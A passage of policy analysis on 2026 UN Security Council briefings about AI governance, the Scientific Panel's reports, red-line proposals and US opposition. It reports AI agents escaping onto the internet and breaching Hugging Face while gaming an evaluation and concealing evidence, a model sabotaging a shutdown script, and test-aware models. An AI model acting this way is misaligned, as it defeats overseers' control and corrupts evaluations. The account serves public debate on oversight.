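Amodei's most concrete request was for "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The idea is that rivals who would never sign a general AI treaty might still agree on a danger they all face. China and the United States have many reasons to compete over AI, but neither would gain if a terrorist group used a model to start a pandemic.

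A ban of this kind would add less to existing law than its name suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already prohibits its parties from developing or producing such weapons by any method, which includes using AI to design them. Resolution 1540 obliges every state to outlaw them for terrorists. To add something new, a ban would have to cover the models themselves. Governments could, for instance, agree to require developers to test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that does. Amodei's phrase could refer either to a ban on using AI to make these weapons or to rules for the models, but only rules for the models would change much.

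He also asked for common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and for evaluation and verification of models' capabilities to keep pace with the technology. dpa-AFX reports three suggestions in his speech, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports another, international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

Altman's requests overlapped with these. He wanted common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in control of them, so that countries could compare evidence and verify whether developers comply. OpenAI had published its own proposal for such standards the day before. He called for "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also called for secure channels through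 which governments, technical experts and operators of infrastructure such as power grids could warn one another.

Altman said the most important choices about AI could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco and should go through democratic processes and governments accountable to their people. He also appealed to governments that are not accountable in this way or do not trust one another. According to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, he said countries that compete and "don’t always like each other very much" had cooperated over powerful new technologies before and should do so again.

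Several members of the Security Council, including China and Russia, are not accountable to voters in the sense Altman presumably meant, yet any agreement that restrains the leading developers would need China. He may have meant that each country should set its own rules democratically and then coordinate with the others on safety. That would fit what OpenAI was asking for in the United States. Two weeks earlier, its head of global affairs had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do. At the UN, by contrast, OpenAI asked for standards and cooperation, which could be binding or not.

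Altman directed some of his remarks at AI developers, who can act on them without waiting for the Council. He urged developers not to build systems unless they could adequately assure that they were safe, followed human intentions and could be monitored, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). He also said that safety work must advance at least as fast as the models' abilities, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*.

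Delangue asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He said Hugging Face had been the first company to publicly disclose a cyberattack by an autonomous agent. He also defended open-source models as a remedy for the imbalance of power he had described, in effect asking governments not to restrict them.

Incident reporting was the only request all three executives shared, but they may have meant different things by it. Altman proposed secure channels for warnings between people with a need to know. Delangue spoke of transparency and drew on a case his company had made public. Confidential reports can move faster and are less likely to reveal a new method to attackers, but they let a company keep its failures from customers and voters. For example, the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia took place in June, about three months before the prime minister disclosed it,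 and a confidential channel alone would not have shortened that delay.

Frederick Humphries of Microsoft, the sixth executive, briefed the Council at Latvia's debate on 24 November 2026. He spoke alongside Mirjana Spoljaric of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has campaigned since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would promise not to attack civilian computer systems in peacetime. States did not adopt it, and the following year Microsoft and more than thirty other technology companies signed a voluntary accord among themselves.

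The table compares the requests executives made at the meetings before that debate. "Left open" means that the executive named a goal but no legal form for it in the published accounts.

| Executive | What he asked for | Whom he asked | Binding? | What the company pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic (2023) | Investment in ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and flaws | Governments | No | Nothing specific |
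| Yann LeCun, Meta (2024) | Open models trained with material from many regions; regulation that does not hinder them | Governments and companies | No | Nothing new; Meta already gave away its Llama models |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (2026) | Common standards for testing, risk assessment and human oversight; fast incident reporting; secure channels | Governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts | Left open at the UN; mandatory in the United States | To slow down on its own in future, as it said it had before |
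| Sam Altman, OpenAI (2026) | No training of models without a strong case that people will keep control | AI developers | No | The same |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2026) | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | All UN member states | Yes, if states made it a treaty or the Council imposed it | To slow down "as much as necessary" for each release to be safe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2026) | Common testing standards; evaluation and verification; incident reporting | The Council and member states | Left open | The same |
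| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face (2026) | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; continued room for open models | Governments and the AI industry | Left open | Nothing specific; the company had disclosed the July attack |

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The speakers became more senior. Anthropic sent a co-founder in 2023 and its chief executive in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive came to New York in person. That shows the companies thought the meeting worth their time, though the presence of world leaders and the press during a summit week would also attract them.

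The requests also moved from measuring AI systems to agreeing on what to do about them. In 2023 Clark wanted governments to be able to measure AI systems before they wrote rules for them. In 2026 Amodei still wanted better measurement, which suggests that the problem Clark described remained, but he also wanted an international ban. Clark had to argue largely from analogy, and nobody in 2023 could have based a request for incident reporting on a case like the one at Hugging Face. By 2026 the executives could point to events that had happened to their companies within the previous few months.

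Altman and Amodei also made pledges about their companies' pace, which Clark had not done. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own in the past and would do so again, and Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary. Both still agreed with Clark, who had told the Council that it should not have to rely on companies. Amodei said that managing the risks is "bigger than any one company".

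Altman unexpectedly repeated part of LeCun's message when he said that standards should not protect established companies and should support developers of open and closed models alike. Delangue went further and treated open models as part of the solution. In 2026, then, the executives agreed that there should be international standards, but not necessarily on how those standards should treat powerful models that anyone can download.

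### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long suspected that AI companies ask for rules that suit them. In October 2023, more than a year before he briefed the Council, LeCun, one of the best known of these critics, publicly accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulation that would let a few companies control the industry. Strict rules on open models would have hurt Meta, so LeCun had his own interest in opposing them, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is right.

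The argument is roughly that safety rules cost small companies nearly as much as large ones. Suppose required tests cost ten million dollars per model. OpenAI could pay that easily, while a small competitor might have to give up. Rules also tend to follow the practice of whoever helps to write them. OpenAI published a proposal for standards one day and asked the Council for standards the next, and Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record on preventing these risks. If governments turned those companies' existing procedures into a global standard, the companies would already comply and everyone else would have to catch up.

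Altman answered that the standards should not lock in incumbents. A promise in a speech is weak evidence, but the kind of rule OpenAI says it wants, based on what a model can do, gives it some support. Under such a rule, a start-up with a modest chatbot would have few duties, and the heaviest ones would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of others. The rule would work less well for open models. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and cut off someone who is trying to build a weapon, but a company that releases a model for download cannot, and users can remove many of the safeguards. A standard that required continuous monitoring could therefore be reasonable on safety grounds and still exclude the developers whom Altman said it should support.

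Another version of the charge is that the companies build and profit from these systems, then try to pass responsibility to governments by telling the Security Council that controlling them is a task for the whole world. Bengio said at the September meeting that the race between companies was the product of their own choices and that they could slow down if they wanted to. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so after their leaders called for a slower pace. This raises the question of why a company keeps making a technology more powerful if its chief executive believes it could endanger humanity.

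The executives' best reply is that a company acting alone can make its own products safer without making the world much safer. If Anthropic left the industry, its customers would buy from someone else, its researchers would probably find other jobs, and the most capable models would come from companies that worry less about safety. On this view, it is consistent to take part in the industry while asking governments to restrain all of it at once. The companies can also say that settling these questions themselves would be worse, because critics would rightly object that nobody had elected them.

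Competition law strengthens the reply. Rival companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking it, even if their purpose is safety. Open Magazine reported, under the headline "AI Safety or Collusion?", that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were facing an antitrust lawsuit in the United States. A government rule that applied to all competitors would greatly reduce the legal risk. Companies may therefore need the state to act before they can hold back products together, even if each says it would be willing to do so.

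But Altman himself weakened the argument from competition. He told the Council that beating other companies was no reason for rash decisions, and that OpenAI did not believe it was trapped in a race that prevented it from slowing down. If that is true, the lack of international rules does not excuse releasing a system whose safety OpenAI cannot assure. The case for rules still stands, because other companies might be less restrained, but OpenAI remains fully responsible for what it releases in the meantime.

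The pledges do not settle the matter either, because each company decides for itself when to slow down. "As much as necessary" could mean a year or no time at all, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has kept its word. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had made a commitment that is easier to check, which was to have independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with real access could at least see whether a company released a model over its own staff's objections, though their contracts would determine whether they could tell anyone.

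The executives' speeches included some advertising, but their warnings were more than that. Altman cited OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, although nobody had independently verified the result. Amodei spoke on the day Anthropic announced a discovery in biology by its Claude model, a finding he called preliminary. Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising too, since a product that might threaten humanity must be very powerful. Bengio, who sells no AI models, told the Council that he knew many people saw the warnings as a marketing stunt, but that the agents' behaviour was well documented and independent experts had confirmed it. OpenAI is also unlikely to have planned, as marketing, for its agents to break into another company and for that company's chief executive to describe the break-in to the world's foreign ministers.

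Companies' responses to proposed binding laws are better evidence of what they want than their statements to the Council. A company risks little by making a request at the UN, particularly when the United States can veto any Council decision and has just said that it opposes global regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for serious harm. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and, after lawmakers made some of them, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. The next year Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

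The record is mixed and differs between companies. OpenAI's opposition in 2024 fits the suspicion that companies prefer regulation that is general and distant. It also fits OpenAI's stated preference for a single national law, which Lehane repeated in his 2026 appeal to Congress. Anthropic has accepted binding rules, at least after getting them softened. Neither company has yet had to choose whether to support a strict international rule with a realistic chance of passing, because no government has proposed one to the Council.

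The charge also applies more to some requests than to others. Common testing standards are the most open to capture, because their effect depends heavily on who writes the tests and the level of capability at which they begin to apply. A ban on AI-made biological weapons offers the companies little commercial advantage, but it would also require little of them unless it included duties for developers. Incident reporting looks the least self-serving. OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies with incidents to report in 2026, and a strict duty to disclose them would have brought both a lot of unwelcome attention. Public disclosure would have brought more of it than the secure channels Altman described, so a government that wants to test the companies' sincerity could start by proposing that they publish reports of serious incidents.

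## The case for binding limits, made by the Secretary-General and scientists

The executives who briefed the Security Council mostly left open whether their proposals should be binding. Guterres and many of the scientists who advise the UN want governments to agree on limits that companies and armies would have to obey.

The Secretary-General and scientists argue for binding limits because AI is improving fast and no one can guarantee much about what it will do. Developers do not know how to make the most capable systems follow instructions reliably, and outsiders cannot check those systems well. A serious failure could cross borders and might be impossible to undo. They consider voluntary restraint inadequate because the companies compete with one another, set their own safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. National laws do not solve the problem either,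 since a system built in a country with weak rules can hurt people anywhere. They therefore want legally binding limits that apply in every country and take effect before the evidence is complete.

### What Guterres has asked for

Guterres was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2018. In July 2023 he proposed that states conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and it would regulate other autonomous weapons. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* reported that he repeated the demand to the Council in September 2025, about a year before the deadline. Meeting the deadline depended largely on the parties to the CCW, any one of which can block a text.

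He also told the Council that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans, not machines, must make any decision to use them. This is probably the easiest of his demands for the great powers to accept. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024, though in a political statement rather than a treaty. The principle would not stop a government from putting AI into its warning systems, so the person making the decision could still rely on a machine for the facts. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

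Guterres has been less specific about civilian AI. In 2025 he asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", protection against AI-made deception in conflicts, and help for countries that lack computing power and training. When the Scientific Panel published its first report in July 2026, he told governments not to wait, because they and their citizens would lose influence over AI the longer it developed without common rules (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

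That September, Guterres came closer to endorsing a regulator. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, issued a non-binding declaration that AI must remain under human direction. Guterres welcomed their leadership and noted the call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

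Of these requests, only the one on autonomous weapons called for a binding treaty by a set date. Guterres has mostly welcomed other people's proposals for a new institution, as he did in 2023. This is partly because his powers are limited. The Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention under Article 99 of the UN Charter, as Guterres did over Gaza in December 2023, but he cannot vote or submit a draft resolution.

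Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and his positions do not bind his successor. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, so a candidate had little reason to campaign for a global AI regulator that the United States rejects. The new Secretary-General will still have some influence, because he or she will staff the Panel within the UN's existing budget, propose its next members, and be in office when governments review the Panel and the Dialogue in September 2027.

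### The Panel's preliminary report

The main scientific support for Guterres's position is the *Preliminary Report* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published on 1 July. The panel's members wrote it in about a month and a half, and its figures run only to May, Ressa said at the launch. She called its contents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Forty people had to agree on the text, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

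Her description is plausible, but a need for consensus would weaken strong claims about AI's benefits as well as its dangers. The forty members affirm only broad agreement with the findings, and none has to endorse every point, so a government cannot tell from the text how many of them accept a particular warning.

The report covers seven areas. The table gives a main finding for each and an example of the evidence.

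| Area | Main finding | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to acting by itself, and methods for evaluating it are falling behind | The software tasks that leading systems can complete have been getting longer at an accelerating rate |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Systems built for a specific task bring real gains where local conditions support them | In a trial in Türkiye, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but worse in a later test without it |
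| Economy | Productivity gains depend on skills and reorganisation, and it is unclear who will capture them | Young American workers in exposed jobs saw a relative fall in employment of about 15%; Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | AI is developing faster than people are reducing its risks | Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, against 20 to 30 a month in 2025 |
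| Human rights, information and democracy | AI can persuade people on a large scale, whether or not its claims are true | Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most languages badly, and people use chatbots for mental health well ahead of the safety evidence | A translation system turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia |
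| Governance and reliability | Rules and standards are fragmented, and few people measure whether they work | The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument |

The findings on capabilities rest partly on test scores. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel warns that such scores can mislead, since a model may have memorised answers from its training data.

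The evidence from cybersecurity is harder to dismiss because it concerns real software. Within a few weeks of testing, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. These findings are evidence of both benefit and danger, since defenders can repair flaws they know about and attackers can exploit them. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic, which built the model involved, and from Mozilla, which was using it.

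One of the Panel's main findings is that safeguards also depend on developers. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some companies restrict models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves and nobody outside verifies it. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent experts assess.

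Better access would not be enough, because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Such a model could behave well during a test and differently afterwards, either because someone instructed it to or because it learned to do so in training. Tests could still reveal problems, but passing one would be less reassuring than it appears. The Panel concludes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating of cases where they do not.

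Some of the Panel's citations are weaker than its conclusions. It cites a 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues for its statement that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. Better evidence was available, such as a 2025 report by the research group Palisade that an OpenAI model had sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. The Panel also relies at several points on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts that Bengio chairs as well, so governments shouldn't count the two reports as independent confirmation of each other.

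### How the Panel states its uncertainty

IPCC reports use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI Panel, which has no such scale, warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but doesn't estimate how likely those outcomes are. Its members may have had no sound basis for a number, but the word "may" gives ministers little help in weighing this risk against others.

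The Panel reports estimates of AI's economic effect that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and AI's cumulative effects on society. Studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, for example, but the Panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. Amodei thought states could most easily agree on this danger. Loss of control is not on the list, but the Panel does not estimate its likelihood either.

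Governments may get a fuller answer from the Panel's comprehensive report, which should inform the Global Dialogue of May 2027, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its* (2026). The most important gap for binding limits is the thin evidence about which rules work in practice, and the Panel plans a separate brief on it. The preliminary report supports the claim that existing safeguards are inadequate, but it doesn't show that a treaty would do better.

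The Panel nevertheless comes close to recommending some laws. It says a balanced approach combines binding legislation with voluntary commitments and technical standards, and that coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. When reporters asked why it had not proposed a body to check new models before release, the co-chairs kept to their rule against recommending policy. Ressa thought this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

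### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Council met on AI, the Panel published its first thematic brief, on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

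The brief distinguishes wrong answers caused by a lack of knowledge from failures in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal. Greater capability usually reduces the first kind but can make the second worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the Panel places the breach in the second group. The agents escaped onto the internet as part of an attempt to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, which no developer had asked them to do.

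About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that OpenAI had not designed for communication between them, according to dpa-AFX. Several defences failed together, including network isolation, monitoring, and the handling of passwords and other credentials.

The Panel draws two lessons from the breach. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which a company can correct with better security and monitoring. The second, which the Panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, stronger security may work only until agents can plan around it. The breach is good evidence for the first lesson, since better isolation would probably have stopped these agents. It is also some evidence for the second, since poor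 isolation doesn't explain why they were trying to get out.

The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the lack of a prediction as a sign of safety. According to the United Nations, it also raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of "collective security" and not just of how companies run themselves. Collective security is the idea behind the Security Council, so the phrase strengthens the case for involving the Council, although the Panel cannot recommend doing so.

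Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are a good reason to want fuller disclosure, but it's less clear which way they would push the Panel's findings. An investor might want the Panel to treat these companies gently, or to publicize how powerful their products are. The September brief was not gentle towards OpenAI, and readers can compare its account of the breach with those of the companies involved.

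### Bengio's two briefings to the Council

Bengio can argue more freely when he speaks for himself. In September 2025, before he joined the Panel, he told the Council that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five years, or perhaps ten. He warned that a few companies or states could gain overwhelming power, that people could use AI maliciously, and that humans could permanently lose control of it. He thought governments should plan for loss of control even if it is unlikely, because it would put all of humanity at risk.

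Bengio overstated one piece of evidence. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the Council that OpenAI had found that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are unavoidable with known designs. OpenAI explained in its paper why ordinary training produces hallucinations, but wrote in its summary that they are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Bengio's larger argument does not depend on this point.

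He asked governments for more research into AI that is safe by design, and for technology to verify agreements between countries that do not trust each other, as in nuclear arms control. He also wanted governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over what companies now decide in private. He has a stake in the first request because LawZero, the non-profit he founded, researches safe-by-design AI.

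By September 2026 he could point to the Hugging Face breach. In his second briefing, he addressed the companies' main excuse, that they are trapped in a race. He said the race "is not a law of nature" but their own choice, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He urged governments to set binding international rules instead of relying on the companies to regulate themselves.

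The Panel's report offers some support for Bengio's claim. Developers had given models with dangerous cyber abilities only to selected organisations, so competition had not forced them to sell everything they built. But delaying a product is easier than delaying research, because a company that keeps a model from the public can still use it to help build the next one. The company can therefore stay ahead of its rivals while appearing to hold back.

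Whether a company is trapped depends on what it would do if its rivals slowed down. Suppose two companies would both be better off if both slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain still more by pushing ahead while the other waited, so neither can trust the other's promise and they need an enforced rule. If each would instead prefer to slow down as long as the other did, they mainly need reliable evidence of what the other is doing. Altman and Amodei spoke to the Council as if they were in the second situation, though their companies' new releases that month are consistent with either.

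Bengio is therefore right that nothing compels a particular company to continue, so companies can't use that as an excuse, but this doesn't mean one company could end the race by stopping. His claim also seems to conflict with his demand for binding rules, which would matter less if companies could be relied on to choose well. He answered this at the July launch, saying that people develop technology under rules and incentives that society can change. On this view, companies choose to race and governments allow it, and binding limits are how governments would forbid it. That works for companies under one government, but it is harder to apply to the rivalry between the United States and China, because no authority above them can change their incentives.

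### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two days before Bengio's first briefing, he and more than 200 other people called on governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an international agreement by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Three research and policy groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

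The list of signatories has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. It includes 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners, such as Geoffrey Hinton, and former presidents, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland. Prominent Chinese scientists signed, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not.

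Bengio and Ressa both signed before they became the Panel's co-chairs. A government that dislikes red lines could reasonably ask whether they can lead a neutral assessment. But their views were public when the other members elected them, and they cannot publish the Panel's findings alone.

The campaign gives examples of possible prohibitions in two groups:

- **Uses of AI:** control over nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, systems that pose as humans, sexual abuse material involving children, and the manipulation of whole populations by systems more persuasive than human experts.
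- **Behaviours of AI:** the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The examples at the launch also included systems that help to make weapons of mass destruction, copy or improve themselves without permission, or cannot be shut down.

The organisers do not endorse any particular item and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, which helps to explain why support is broad. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons and someone who worries only about self-improving AI can sign the same text. The signatures therefore show that many serious people want some prohibitions, but not that they want the same ones.

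The organisers also argue that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that states can agree on. That seems right for nuclear launches, which Biden and Xi had already discussed, but not for autonomous weapons, which several military powers are developing. On mass surveillance, the organisers point out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a prohibition in a 2021 recommendation. The recommendation is not binding, and some members have continued the practice.

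Governments had announced no such agreement by early December 2026. The closest is the declaration by 22 countries, which neither defines a prohibition nor provides for enforcement. The deadline was ambitious because it gave governments about fifteen months. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks in 1963, but only after years of failed talks, and the treaty dealt with a single activity. A missed deadline can still be useful if governments have to explain why they missed it, but a campaign set this one and no government had promised to meet it.

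### Whether the science is settled enough for law

Opponents of binding limits can cite the Panel's caution against its co-chairs. The Panel cannot say how large the biological risk is, gives no probability for loss of control, and does not know which rules work. A law based on this evidence might prohibit the wrong thing, and treaties are slow to amend. An AI treaty written in 2020, for example, would probably have included little about AI agents.

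The Panel replies that governments face what it calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence to make good rules, but AI develops faster than researchers can study it, so the evidence may arrive too late to be of use. Governments that act early can repeal a rule if the danger proves small, but those that wait may be unable to reverse the harm if the danger proves real. This is a strong argument for rules that impose little burden and are easy to change, but a weaker one for a sweeping ban, which could delay useful medicines and might last for decades after the reasons for it had gone.

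Governments have made binding environmental law before the science was settled. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when scientists were still establishing that industrial chemicals caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The first version required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out. A treaty on AI could also start with modest limits and use the Panel's annual reports to decide when to tighten them.

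The comparison has limits because officials could count tonnes of a chemical, whereas the Panel itself complains that nobody can reliably measure what an AI model can do. A rule barring models above a certain level of danger would need a dependable test for that level. That requirement is a serious problem for several proposed red lines on AI behaviour, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves.

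Other rules require much less science. States can keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, or require companies to give independent evaluators access, without forecasting how AI will develop. A duty to report serious incidents would need little more than a definition of a serious incident, and the reports would supply some of the evidence that opponents of binding limits say is missing.

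## The United States and the case against a global regulator

Binding limits like those Guterres and Bengio want would need the consent of the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their main competitors are based. Since September 2025 the US government has told the UN that it will not accept global governance of AI. Under the previous president, Joe Biden, American diplomats had sponsored UN texts on the subject.

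### From sponsor to opponent

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, ThePrint reported. In March 2024 it sponsored resolution 78/265, the General Assembly's first on AI, which passed without a vote. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired the Council's AI meeting that December. In his speech there, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* (2024), Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked Blinken for American leadership in AI governance.

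Biden's administration never proposed a global regulator. Resolution 78/265 and the declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 were both non-binding. In September 2024 the administration signed a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, but did not ratify it before Biden left office. The sharpest change under Donald Trump is therefore that the United States now opposes some of the UN's non-binding work on AI.

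In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported cooperation between "likeminded nations". But it complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

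Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Analysts at the Stimson Center noted the change in tone.

According to the United Nations transcript, Kratsios argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he thought were holding back progress. The Biden and Trump administrations both worried about repressive governments using AI. Biden's diplomats warned about this at UN meetings, but Kratsios thought that central control would make the danger worse.

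At the Assembly's 2025 session, the United States told the First Committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

### The vote against the Panel

On 12 February 2026, when the Assembly was due to appoint the Scientific Panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. "With sovereignty in mind", its representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that she urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition this century. A country that leads in a technology has more to lose from rules that apply to everyone, so other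 governments are suspicious of the sovereignty argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, replied that AI creates an interdependence requiring "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote. Several close American partners, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined a European Union statement welcoming the Panel.

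The American objection does not fit the Panel well, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and is not allowed to recommend policy. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had already answered in September 2025 that regulation stays with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News report. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel and the Global Dialogue might lead to, because an earlier draft had given the Dialogue a stronger outcome and the Assembly can revise the terms of both bodies in 2027.

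No move toward global AI rules at the UN could bind the United States without its consent. But other countries could turn UN recommendations into national laws, which American companies would have to follow when they did business there.

### Trump's "globalist scheme" and the alternative

Trump spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, a day after the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026). He also said that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence". Reuters reported that he promised to encourage AI while watching it closely through the Department of Justice.

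Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that Trump compared people who warn about AI with those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. A failed prediction is a reason to place less trust in the person who made it, but it has no bearing on what OpenAI's agents did in July, which was the main evidence Bengio took to the Council the day after Trump's address.

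Kratsios gave the Council a more detailed case at the same meeting. According to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, he accepted that AI was advancing rapidly but said this was no reason to pause it or constrain it with new global structures. He said Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

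His alternative relies on national expertise and voluntary exchange. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said the United States had worked with leading laboratories on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software weaknesses, and clarified which existing law enforcement tools cover harmful uses. Governments could still discuss AI and learn from each other, provided the discussion did not "drift towards global governance".

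In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered in New Delhi that February, he had also promised other countries American AI exports, help from several public lenders to pay for them, and Peace Corps volunteers to help put them to use. He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents. For a developing country that mostly wants access, this is a more concrete offer than anything the Global Dialogue has produced, although the United States would be selling the technology.

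### The argument and its premises

American officials have not set out their case as a formal argument, but their speeches and plans supply most of one:

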